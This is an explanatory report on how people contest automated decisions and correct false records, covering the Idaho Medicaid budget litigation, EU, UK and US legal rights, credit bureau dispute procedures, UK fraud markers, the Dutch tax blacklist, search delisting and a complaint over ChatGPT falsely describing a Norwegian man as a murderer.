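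The department first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret". The court made it hand over the spreadsheets, including old versions, to any participant who asked, and provided for the plaintiffs' services to continue or be restored in the meantime. People in their position usually get neither disclosure nor continued services, but the plaintiffs still could not win an appeal. The ACLU of Idaho said the notice and hearing system made it "virtually impossible" to challenge a budget, even for someone who could show the formula was faulty.

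The lawyers therefore relied on due process, the constitutional rule that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is entitled to. In March 2016 the federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered the department to develop substantial new safeguards, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016). He held that it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The following year the department agreed in a settlement to replace the budget tool and improve the appeals process.

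Three years later the new tool did not exist. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho planned shorter deadlines for the tool and longer ones for restructuring services, but did not yet set any dates.

The argument over secrecy resumed when the department wanted to base budgets on a commercial questionnaire, the Supports Intensity Scale, without showing participants the manual. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reported that a magistrate judge had told the department to disclose the manual to people who asked for it in a budget appeal, or find another supplier. The department tried to have the ruling changed and lost, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

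The court denied the plaintiffs' first request to hold the department in contempt because the settlement required the parties to try dispute resolution before returning to court (Winmill, 2024, *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*). In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help the two sides choose and introduce a new tool. When the plaintiffs renewed their request, they accused the department of "dragging its feet". The department replied that it had substantially complied and that unforeseen problems had delayed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The court found the department in contempt in March 2025 (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*).

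The replacement was still not in use in 2026, when News From The States reported that some Idaho lawmakers blamed a court order in the case for the delay. A person whose budget the department cut in 2011 would by then have waited about fifteen years for the fair system that the settlement promised. The ACLU of Idaho lists the case as "Won", which is a fair description of the rulings, and participants did gain the right to see how the state calculates their budgets.

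### How organisations respond

Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people contested an AI system, including the Idaho lawsuit. They searched a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news reports, and found 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones raised nothing new. Three researchers then read the press coverage, court papers and official statements for each case and sorted the material by recurring theme, a method called thematic analysis.

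They found six kinds of response:

- Denying responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity.
- Denying or playing down the harm. Officials in Arkansas, where a formula had sharply cut home care for nearly half of recipients, pointed out that some people had gained hours.
- Restricting the right to challenge. Arkansas also argued that people had to exhaust its internal appeals before going to court.
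- Defending the algorithm, either by praising its objectivity or by blaming the staff who used it. Detroit's police chief put a wrongful arrest down to "poor investigative work" after a false facial-recognition match.
- Keeping the evidence secret, as Idaho tried to do.
- Making small concessions, or large ones slowly.

The police chief may have had a point, and Pi and colleagues accept that blaming the operator is sometimes justified. These responses also need not be cynical, since an organisation that sincerely believes its system works will say much the same things. Each response still takes up the challenger's time, and several can follow one another in a single case. The Idaho department, for example, used secrecy, restrictions on appeals and delay.

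Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes into four groups: relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of the system, wider changes in policy or practice, and little or no change. A case can have more than one outcome. They recorded withdrawal of the system in 16 of the 43 cases, but compensation or restitution in only seven. In one case, a judge dismissed major parts of a lawsuit by a woman who was pregnant when Detroit police wrongly arrested her, although her case contributed to reforms in the department.

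These counts are not success rates, because Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which over-represent dramatic cases and organisations under pressure from the press. Someone who wrote to a benefit office, received no reply and gave up would not appear. The collection also includes copyright suits, a dispute over a data centre and a hunger strike outside an AI company, which have little bearing on Ruth's chances. The study is more useful as a guide to what an organisation is likely to argue.

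### Rights in force in December 2026

The Idaho plaintiffs won under the constitution, which required the state's health department, as a public body, to follow a fair procedure. Newby won because the court held Adelphi, which is private, to its own rules. Neither won under a law about AI. Newer laws on automated decisions add other ways to contest a decision, but most apply only in limited circumstances.

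The best-known provision for contesting an automated decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the organisation relies on a contract or on the person's consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, as a benefit agency might, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

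Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The court held in SCHUFA (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. It held in Dun & Bradstreet (2025) that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to test a model with other inputs and to learn whether equally good models disagree about them, but they cite no judgment that has adopted this reading.

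Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with significant adverse effects on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. The affected person may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to have the decision changed. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The article is outside the postponed chapter but depends on its definition of a high-risk system, so anyone who invokes the article before December 2027 can expect a dispute about whether it applies yet.

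The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, though the limits are tighter where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. HMRC maintained that its staff had suspended child benefit by hand. If so, the parents affected had to rely on other rules.

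The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision, although credit reporting has its own dispute procedure. Minnesota has one of the clearest state rights. Since July 2025, its privacy law has let people question the result when a company's automated profiling leads to a significant decision about them. They can learn the reason, see the data and, if the data was wrong, have the company correct it and reconsider. The company must also tell them, where feasible, what they could do to get a different decision in future. The law does not bind government bodies, so it would not have helped Ruth. California's rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, let people opt out of some automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Colorado passed a right of appeal with human review in 2024 but postponed it before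 it took effect.

### Whether an individual right is enough

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the best-known case for an individual right to contest automated decisions. Most American proposals at the time focused on governing whole systems, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argued that people also need this right, modelled on due process, and that it would fit a long American legal tradition. An audit may find that a system is accurate overall, but that does not help the minority of people whose cases it gets wrong.

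They also pointed out that the GDPR gives little detail on what contesting a decision involves. A legislature could write detailed rules or a broad standard of fairness, and it could cover only procedure or also define when the challenger should win. Newby's case suggests that detailed rules help. Adelphi's code entitled Newby to an adviser and he did not get one, so the judge did not have to debate whether Adelphi had been fair.

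The main objection to an individual right is that it puts the work on the person already harmed. People who have just lost an income must learn the rules, find documents and meet deadlines. The claimants whom Shefer and colleagues interviewed found even successful appeals very stressful. Money and expertise also matter a lot. In Stewart's collection, government agencies and well-resourced public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, while 11 of the other 35 litigants obtained none. Case workers and free legal help would narrow that gap, but they need funding.

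The second part of the objection is that winning may change nothing for anybody else. Pi and colleagues found that organisations often settle individual claims to avoid wider reform, as Arkansas did when it adjusted the care of particular plaintiffs and resisted an audit. Marber's order was also limited, because she cleared only one student's record, although her criticism of an officer who hears appeals against his own rulings would seem to apply to every Adelphi student who had appealed to him. The Idaho plaintiffs avoided this problem by suing as a class, but their case has taken fourteen years.

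Neither part is a good reason to withhold the right. Without it, Ruth would have to wait for the agency to discover its own mistake. But the law could also require an organisation that loses an appeal to look for the same error in its other decisions and correct it. If Ruth had won in her first month because the program mishandled two-weekly pay, the agency could have searched its files for everyone else paid every two weeks and corrected any errors without those people having to appeal.

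## How credit reporting corrects wrong records

After the caseworker cancels the finding against Ruth, a credit bureau still lists the $3,000 debt that the debt collector reported. She has to start again with a different organisation, under a different law, to get it removed.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, governs the oldest large system for correcting automated files about people. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on most American adults and sell reports from them to lenders, employers and landlords. Banks, card companies and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers, supply the information. As the news organisation ProPublica (2026) points out, Americans cannot opt out of credit reporting, so they depend heavily on being able to correct mistakes.

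### From the consumer to the furnisher and back

Ruth writes to tell the bureau that the agency has cancelled the debt, and encloses the agency's letter. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau has five business days to notify the debt collector and must pass on all the relevant information she sent. It must also carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge, within 30 days of receiving her dispute. If she sends further evidence during that time, the bureau can usually take up to 15 more days.

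The debt collector checks its records and replies to the bureau, which must consider Ruth's evidence as well as the reply. If the bureau finds the entry inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it, it must promptly delete or correct the entry. The bureau then has five business days to send her the result in writing, with a revised copy of her report. If she asks how the bureau reached the result, it must tell her within 15 days.

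The rule on unverifiable entries favors consumers. Ruth's entry should be deleted if the collector has lost the paperwork or never answers. Some accurate entries are deleted the same way, which gives people a reason to dispute genuine bad debts.

The bureau may stop investigating a dispute that it reasonably decides is frivolous, for instance because the consumer sent too little information. It must then tell the consumer within five business days, give its reasons and say what else it needs.

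A correction at one bureau may not reach the other two. The Act requires the three bureaus to run a shared system that lets a furnisher report an error to all of them, so a collector that admits its mistake can correct every file at once. But if one bureau deletes the entry because the collector never replied, the others may keep it until Ruth disputes it with them too.

### After the investigation

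If the bureau sides with the collector, Ruth can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write a clear summary, and it must include the statement or a summary of it whenever it reports the debt again. A landlord who reads the whole report may take her explanation seriously, but the statement does not change her credit score, and a lender that looks only at the score won't see it.

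If the bureau deletes the debt, she can ask it to tell people who have already seen the entry, but she has to name them. They must have received her report in the past two years for employment purposes, or in the past six months for any other purpose. The debt was on her file for most of a year, so a lender that rejected her early on may fall outside the six months.

The bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must notify Ruth within five business days of restoring it. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted entries from reappearing. However, in a lawsuit against Experian, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, alleges that the company's checks stop only the same furnisher from reporting a deleted debt again. If Ruth's collector sold her debt, the buyer could report the $3,000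 under its own name, and she would have to dispute it again. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), Experian could catch many such cases by comparing the original creditor, the balance and the date of the first missed payment.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, notes that consumers can also sue a bureau or furnisher that fails to investigate reasonably. Ruth can sue the debt collector, as the furnisher, for this only if she disputed the debt through a bureau. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact both the bureau and the furnisher. She could claim her losses and lawyer's fees, although since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) people have often been unable to sue for damages in federal court if nobody else has seen the false entries.

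### How a code can confirm an error

Bureaus and furnishers mostly communicate through a web platform called e-OSCAR, and the CFPB's complaint describes how Experian uses it. Experian denies the allegations, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

The bureau sends the furnisher a one-page form with the consumer's details, the account as it currently appears and a three-digit code for the type of dispute. The bureau may add a short description or attach the consumer's documents. The furnisher answers with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is accurate, or that the bureau should change or delete it. The two typically have no other contact about the dispute.

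A dispute code can leave out the consumer's main point. Suppose a man owes $5,000 on a card and the company agrees to accept $3,000 as full settlement, but later reports the other $2,000 as unpaid. Experian's website tells him to choose "Account paid in full". The CFPB says Experian converts this into code 106, a general query about the account's status. Experian's staff use a separate code for settlements, 010, when disputes arrive by phone or post, but the website doesn't offer it. A clerk at the card company who sees code 106 may look up the account, find $2,000 outstanding and confirm the entry.

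Even the right code might not help Ruth. The debt collector compares the bureau's entry with its own file, which it created before the agency cancelled the debt. The amounts match because the bureau copied its entry from that file, so the collector confirms the debt. It has checked only that the bureau copied the error correctly. Someone would have to read the agency's letter, or call the agency, to find out that she owes nothing.

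The credit bureau is supposed to catch such mistakes. The CFPB alleges that Experian regularly accepted furnishers' answers despite contrary evidence in the consumer's documents or its own files. Some answers were clearly impossible, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the balance had reached zero. Experian allegedly sometimes changed such figures to make them look consistent without asking the furnisher which were right. Some of its letters reporting dispute results told consumers only that an item "was either updated or deleted".

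Equifax seems to have had the same problem as Experian. In January 2025 it agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and change its dispute process after the CFPB found "excessive deference to furnishers" (CFPB, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*).

It makes sense for the bureau to give the lender some deference, because the lender has the loan agreement and the payment history. The bureau was never party to the loan and may not be able to tell a genuine letter from a forged one. But the Act requires the bureau to consider the consumer's evidence, and that requirement has no effect if the bureau always accepts the lender's answer.

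### Rebecca Sheppard's debt

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because her credit reports listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She had been planning to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home, but told ProPublica that she could not qualify to buy one with the loan on her file.

She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the request had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. They had not responded in court when ProPublica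 published her story, and TransUnion declined to discuss individual cases.

Deference to the lender does not fully explain this outcome, since by December the lender's representative had taken her side in writing. Perhaps the account manager knew the truth but the lender's computer still had the old entry. A bureau employee who read the letter could have called the account manager to clear this up.

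Low staffing may prevent that. According to ProPublica's figures, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes in 2021. The disputes covered 38 million items, or about 222,000 per worker. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would have about 32 seconds for each item.

The time workers actually spend on each item differs from that average, because software can turn an online dispute into a code and send it on without anyone at the bureau reading it, one letter may dispute a dozen items, and the furnishers' staff do some of the work. If software had handled 90% of the items, workers would have had almost five and a half minutes for each remaining item. That is long enough to read a letter, but nobody at TransUnion would have looked at the other 34 million items. The company says it has since added staff but will not say how many.

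Experian typically handles over a million disputes a month, according to the CFPB's complaint, and Equifax about 765,000, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025).

### How many reports contain errors

The best-known estimate of credit report errors comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, another US regulator. Researchers helped about 1,000 people check their reports and dispute any mistakes. According to the National Consumer Law Center, one in five had a verified error, and one in twenty had an error serious enough to get them refused credit or charged more for it. Applied to everyone with a credit file, those shares come to over 40 million and 10 million people.

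The study counted an error as verified if a bureau changed the report after a dispute. Sheppard's $240,000 loan would not have counted, because all three bureaus confirmed it. Some accurate entries probably counted as errors because their furnishers failed to answer in time. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than one in five.

Consumer Reports published newer surveys in 2021 and 2024. According to the headline of the second, more than a quarter of people found serious mistakes. The National Consumer Law Center describes these results as similar to those of 2012, but they are less comparable than that suggests because the surveys relied on volunteers' own reports of errors and did not test whether a bureau would agree. The surveys still give some reason to think the problem persists.

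A record can also be wrong because information is missing. Deleting an entry, the usual remedy for a false debt, does not fix this kind of error. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and refused to restore it. Lenders then told him he did not have enough years of credit, although he had been paying the mortgage for a decade.

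### What happened to complaints in 2025

The bureaus do not publish how often people win direct disputes. The public figures cover only complaints that go through the CFPB, which forwards them to the company and records its reply. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, of which 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2019 it received about 150,000.

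Companies closed 40% of the 2025 complaints with what the CFPB calls non-monetary relief, which usually means they changed or deleted something in a report. They closed another 51% with only an explanation, and most of the rest with an administrative response, which a company can use if, for example, it suspects fraud. Only 0.02% of complaints, or roughly 1,000, led to a payment, so the process hardly ever compensates people for what an error cost them.

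ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's relief rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had dropped by about half by October. Equifax's relief mostly kept pace with its complaints.

In June 2026 the CFPB gave a more favorable account, announcing that the three bureaus had closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because complaints about the three bureaus roughly doubled, from 2.5 million to 5.1 million, so the share closed with relief fell from about 52% to 41%. Equifax and TransUnion must have closed almost all of the 2.1 million.

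Companies also decide for themselves what counts as relief. The CFPB found that they had used different definitions, so the gap between two bureaus may partly reflect how they label their replies. A sudden change within one bureau is harder to attribute to labeling, although a company can change its labels too.

ProPublica links the falls in relief to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. In February 2025 a new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered a stop to nearly all of the agency's work. That month the agency dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion, and talks over the company's handling of disputes ended. Equifax, by contrast, had just accepted a legally binding order that lasts for years. Relief has changed with regulatory pressure before. According to the CFPB, the three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of eligible complaints in 2019 and in less than 2% in 2021. The rate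 recovered after the agency publicly criticised them in 2022.

Three companies are too few to prove the link, and two facts complicate it. The order against Equifax does not specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB, and Experian, whose rate fell furthest, is the only bureau the CFPB is still suing over disputes. A binding order may influence a company more than a lawsuit it hopes to win.

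### Mass-produced disputes

The bureaus say instead that many complaints are illegitimate, and that credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad marks, file large numbers of them. The CFPB now largely agrees, and also blames social media influencers and AI tools that file on people's behalf. The rule on unverifiable entries gives credit-repair firms a business model, because a firm that disputes every bad mark on a client's report, true or false, can expect some furnishers not to answer.

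This could account for much of the fall at TransUnion. If complaints double and all the extra ones are worthless, a fair bureau's relief rate will halve. TransUnion also says it now sends third-party complaints that lack sufficient documentation to an internal channel. But the same arithmetic would have taken Experian only from 20% to 10%. Worthless complaints also don't explain why Equifax avoided a similar fall, especially since the CFPB's form lets people send a complaint to up to four companies in one session. ProPublica found one Texan who had complained about a fraudulent account and received relief from Equifax but not from the other two.

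Nobody knows how many complaints are illegitimate. The National Consumer Law Center notes that in 2024 companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party. A firm that hides its involvement well would not be counted. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints of all kinds for suspected fraud, around 8% of those the CFPB sent them. One bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of those returns, so the total may depend more on that bureau's methods than on the complaints themselves.

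Experian's *CFPB Factsheet* (2021) argued that a small group makes most of the submissions, citing about 259,000 submissions from 56,000 submitters in 2020, an average of fewer than five each. If Experian counted a complaint to each bureau separately, a person who wrote to all three twice about one error would account for six submissions.

The bureaus' attempts to filter out such complaints also catch genuine ones. The CFPB (2023) described an earlier finding that the bureaus had failed to review most of the complaints in question because they suspected, without substantiating it, that third parties were involved. According to the law firm Goodwin, the CFPB was also concerned in 2023 that the bureaus' software rejected batches of complaints that shared phrases, which could catch people who had used ChatGPT to help them write. An honest person with poor English has good reason to use a chatbot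 or a template. Sheppard's postcard may be another such mistake, since TransUnion thought a genuine dispute came from someone else.

The bureaus also reuse replies on a large scale. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identified nearly identical responses that bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. Standard replies are fine for routine problems, but they cannot address the specifics of a letter from a loan's account manager.

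### Changes to the rules since 2025

The basic dispute procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act remains in place, and recent changes have mostly concerned how the CFPB does its job. In May 2025 the agency withdrew almost all of its guidance on the Act, according to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026). Two months later a Texas court struck down a rule that would have kept most medical debt off credit reports. The CFPB had joined the industry groups in asking the court to do so.

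In February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of warnings to its complaint form. Consumers must now confirm that they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau and waited 45 days. The National Consumer Law Center objects that no law requires this. It also points out that about 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, which the dispute process may not help with.

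Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) lists more changes from June: two-factor identity checks for online accounts, clearer rules on how companies classify their replies, and a possible new way for bureaus to send back complaints from people who have not first filed a dispute. The identity checks could help people like Sheppard if the bureaus accept them as proof that a complaint is genuine. Consistent definitions of relief would make the statistics more useful.

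The requirement to dispute first is riskier, because bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether a dispute took place. In the CFPB's 2025 report, around 90% of consumers who complained about wrong information or poor investigations said they had already disputed the problem, but Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of its cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* reports that the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the bureau says the consumer did not dispute first. If TransUnion's records decided the matter, up to 60 of every 100 complainants could be turned away despite saying they had disputed first. They would have to return to the bureau's own process, whose results are not public.

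As the CFPB withdraws, more enforcement may fall to state attorneys general and to consumers who sue. Sheppard sued after four other attempts failed, but many people with smaller debts will not find a lawsuit worth the trouble.

### How Germany differs

Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, also relies on information from lenders, but it must follow the GDPR. A person can demand that it correct inaccurate data without undue delay. It normally has one month to respond, and up to two more for complicated requests. If it corrects an entry, it must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person does not have to name these recipients, and the duty is not limited to disclosures made in the past six months.

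The larger difference is that a person in Germany can require the bureau to restrict use of a disputed entry while checking it, which generally means storing the entry without passing it on to lenders. The American Act has no such general rule, so the false debt stays on Ruth's report throughout the investigation, and she could lose a flat because of it before she wins her dispute.

An automatic restriction in the United States would also give credit-repair firms something valuable to sell, because a client with genuine bad debts could dispute them all just before applying for a mortgage. A narrower rule could suspend an entry only when the consumer sends a document from the lender, a court or a public agency showing that she does not owe the debt. The bureau would still have to check for forgeries, but it could do so by contacting the issuer. Sheppard's letter from the account manager and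 Ruth's letter from the benefit agency would both have qualified.

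## Removing copies from other databases, search results and AI systems

The law provides a procedure for removing a false debt from a credit report, but the procedures for removing most other copies of Ruth's fraud finding are weaker or don't exist.

Cancelling the finding does not remove the copies held by other organisations, because each made its own entry, usually with no live link to the agency's record. Suppose the agency publishes the names of people it has penalised. A data broker, which collects and sells personal information, downloads the list. A background-check firm buys the broker's file and uses it in reports for employers. A local news site runs a story, a search engine indexes the page, and an AI developer collects it with billions of others as training data. Another public body may add the people named to a register of suspected fraudsters. By the time a caseworker cancels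 the finding, most organisations holding a copy have never dealt with the agency.

A correction reaches a smaller share of the copies at each step along such a chain. Suppose the agency gives the finding to four organisations, each of those passes it to five more, and each of those to another five, which makes 124 copies. If a correction has an 80% chance of getting through at each step, it will reach about 67 of them and leave 57 wrong.

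### The duty to tell earlier recipients

Article 19 of the GDPR requires nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, including SCHUFA, to pass on its corrections to those who received the data. If the person concerned asks, the organisation must also tell her who they are. The EU's Court of Justice held in Österreichische Post (2023) that someone who asks to see her data can normally insist on the recipients' names rather than a description such as "marketing companies".

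The article sets no deadline for telling recipients and does not require the sender to check that they acted. An organisation that kept no list of recipients may say that it cannot tell them. Organisations also have no way of knowing who copied a public web page. Article 17 partly covers that case. An organisation that has to erase data it published must take reasonable steps to tell others holding copies that the person wants those copies removed. News publishers can rely on exemptions for journalism.

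The closest American equivalent is the Privacy Act of 1974. When a federal agency corrects a record, it must inform everyone to whom it recorded disclosing it, and it must record most disclosures outside the agency. But the Act does not bind state agencies such as Ruth's. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a debt collector that finds its information was wrong must promptly tell the credit bureaus, but the bureaus have to send the correction only to those past recipients of her credit report whom Ruth names.

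The same Act covers background-check firms. When a firm gives an employer public records that could hurt an applicant's chances, it must either tell her when it does so or follow strict procedures to keep those records complete and up to date. The employer must give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. Ruth, or someone whose sealed arrest record had resurfaced, could then point out the error. However, the employer does not have to hold the job open for the 30 days a dispute can take.

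Data brokers often argue that the Act does not cover them. California has gone furthest in regulating them. Its residents can use one state website to ask every registered broker to delete their data, and from August 2026 brokers must check for new requests every 45 days. Brokers must also keep deleting data about anyone who has made a request, since they may buy it again. However, the law exempts much information from public records, so brokers might not have to delete a fraud finding that an agency had published.

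### Fraud markers in the UK

Some registers exist to pass on accusations, such as the database run by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation. Banks and other members use it to record suspected fraud for each other to see. Each record, called a marker, usually stays for six years. The process that leads to a marker may begin with a bank's automated monitoring, or with another bank's report that the money in an account came from a scam.

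Someone who wants a marker removed complains to the organisation that placed it, and then to Cifas. If both refuse, the Financial Ombudsman Service can decide the complaint, but according to Mondaq, the person must apply within six months of the bank's final decision.

Recent decisions differ in how they describe the evidence a bank needs. In one, the ombudsman Sandra Quinn told the payment company Monese to remove a marker from a customer, Mr B. She believed his "friends" were involved in something improper, but her doubts amounted to "no more than a suspicion", and there was too little evidence that he knew the money was fraudulent. In another, Janet Millington let Barclays keep a marker because it had reasonable grounds to suspect its customer of committing or attempting fraud. The decisions are compatible if reasonable grounds require evidence about what the customer did or knew, not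 just unease about him. A customer who read both might still struggle to work out what he had to disprove.

A marker can therefore satisfy the rules and still be wrong. The ombudsman can uphold one without finding that the customer committed fraud, so an honest person whose behaviour looks suspicious may lose. One Revolut customer received two payments totalling £475, which another bank had reported as fraudulent. He said that a friend who could not use his own card had borrowed the account. Few people document such a favour, and he had no evidence of it. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service declined to ask Revolut to remove the marker. Chandni Green, who rejected a complaint against TSB, wrote that the Cifas test requires businesses to apply clear criteria rather than "make judgements on each individual customer". This makes decisions more consistent but puts people with unusual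 explanations at some disadvantage.

Correcting one record may leave another unchanged. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, Barclays accepted that it should have removed a default from a customer's credit file once he had repaid his overdraft. It offered him £200 but kept the Cifas marker. A marker's purpose can also be unclear to the person it describes. A Capital One customer demanded an apology and compensation for a marker that, the ombudsman explained, recorded him as a victim of impersonation.

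The harm is also hard to prove. Another Barclays customer, Mr V, blamed a marker for a failed mortgage application and trouble with two other banks. The Financial Ombudsman Service was not persuaded that the marker was the only reason he missed out on the mortgage, and considered Barclays' £200 offer reasonable. Cifas tells its members to make their own enquiries before refusing anyone, so a lender that turns a customer down can usually cite its own reason.

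### The Dutch tax authority's blacklist

The Dutch tax authority kept a register of possible fraud by about 270,000 people, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which it switched off in February 2020. The Dutch data protection regulator later fined the authority €3.7 million, partly because the register contained inaccurate information and kept it for too long.

Switching off FSV did not retrieve the information staff had already taken from it. In January 2023, nearly three years later, the government was still tracing where that information had gone. Rijksoverheid published follow-up research, including an analysis of 79 shared mailboxes, alongside its answers to MPs about compensation (*Antwoorden op Kamervragen over Uitwerking beleid tegemoetkoming FSV*, 2023). If staff can export entries by email, a register's access log is not enough to find the copies.

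A search of mailboxes can find a list, but not the decisions officials made after reading it. A file may record that an official turned someone down, but not why the official distrusted them. One solution is to look for the bad decisions directly. A 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament, published by 1848, refers to a bill to compensate people whose out-of-court debt settlements the tax authority wrongly refused. The bill's title defines these people by the refusal, so those who qualify would not first have to find their names in an old spreadsheet.

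### Search results and old news stories

Since the Google Spain ruling in 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to stop showing certain results when someone searches for their name. Lawyers call this delisting. The page stays online, and searches for other words in it will still find it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that Google generally has to delist a result only on European versions of its search engine.

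The search engine weighs the request against the public's interest in the information. A person who says the page is false has to show that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate, but the court held in 2022 that she does not need a judgment against the publisher. A letter stating that Ruth did not commit fraud and owes nothing would be strong evidence, though a vague apology for "confusion" might not be.

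The United States has no comparable right, so people there depend on publishers' goodwill. In 2018 the news site cleveland.com began considering requests to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. In 2021 The Boston Globe started its Fresh Start programme, under which a committee can add an update to a story, remove a name or hide the story from search engines. Cleveland.com later got a grant from Google to build software that would look for such stories without waiting for a request, much as a look-back audit does.

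The main objection to removal is that it hides true history. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), a Connecticut woman sued over reports of her arrest. Prosecutors had dropped the charges and state law treated her as never arrested, but a federal appeals court held that the law did not make accurate reports of the arrest false. Readers may also have good reason to look up an old accusation against a politician or a builder. And if a newspaper deletes every story about wrongly accused claimants, it also removes the evidence that the agency accused them.

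When a flag was false, a publisher can meet most of this objection by updating the story. The agency did accuse Ruth of fraud and later cancelled the finding, so an accurate history includes both. The correction should go in the headline, because many people see only the search result, and those who remember the old version may keep believing it anyway. For a private person, delisting is also reasonable. Historians could still find the story, but an employer searching her name would not.

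### The ChatGPT murder complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal past, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the answer described two boys, aged seven and ten, found dead in a pond near Trondheim. Some details were right, including the genders of Holmen's three children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such details could make the false claims more convincing to someone who knew him.

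In March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it had since updated. Ireland's regulator took over as lead authority, and the complaint was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. Nobody has yet decided whether the accuracy rule entitles someone in Holmen's position to the remedy he wants.

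There is some doubt about how the answer arose. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that noyb had released only a screenshot of the conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off, and other accounts could produce the same claim.

A chatbot's answers vary, so a few answers without the accusation are weak evidence that it has stopped making it. If it accuses someone in 5% of its answers, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 answers will all omit the accusation. A tester would need about 300 answers, all without the accusation, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and that result would apply only to the chatbot version and question tested.

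### Retrieved, stored and invented statements

How to correct an AI system's false statement depends on where the statement came from. The system may have found the claim in an old news story, since many AI systems search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. It may have stored the claim in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training to make the model better at predicting text. Or it may have invented the claim, as ChatGPT apparently did with Holmen.

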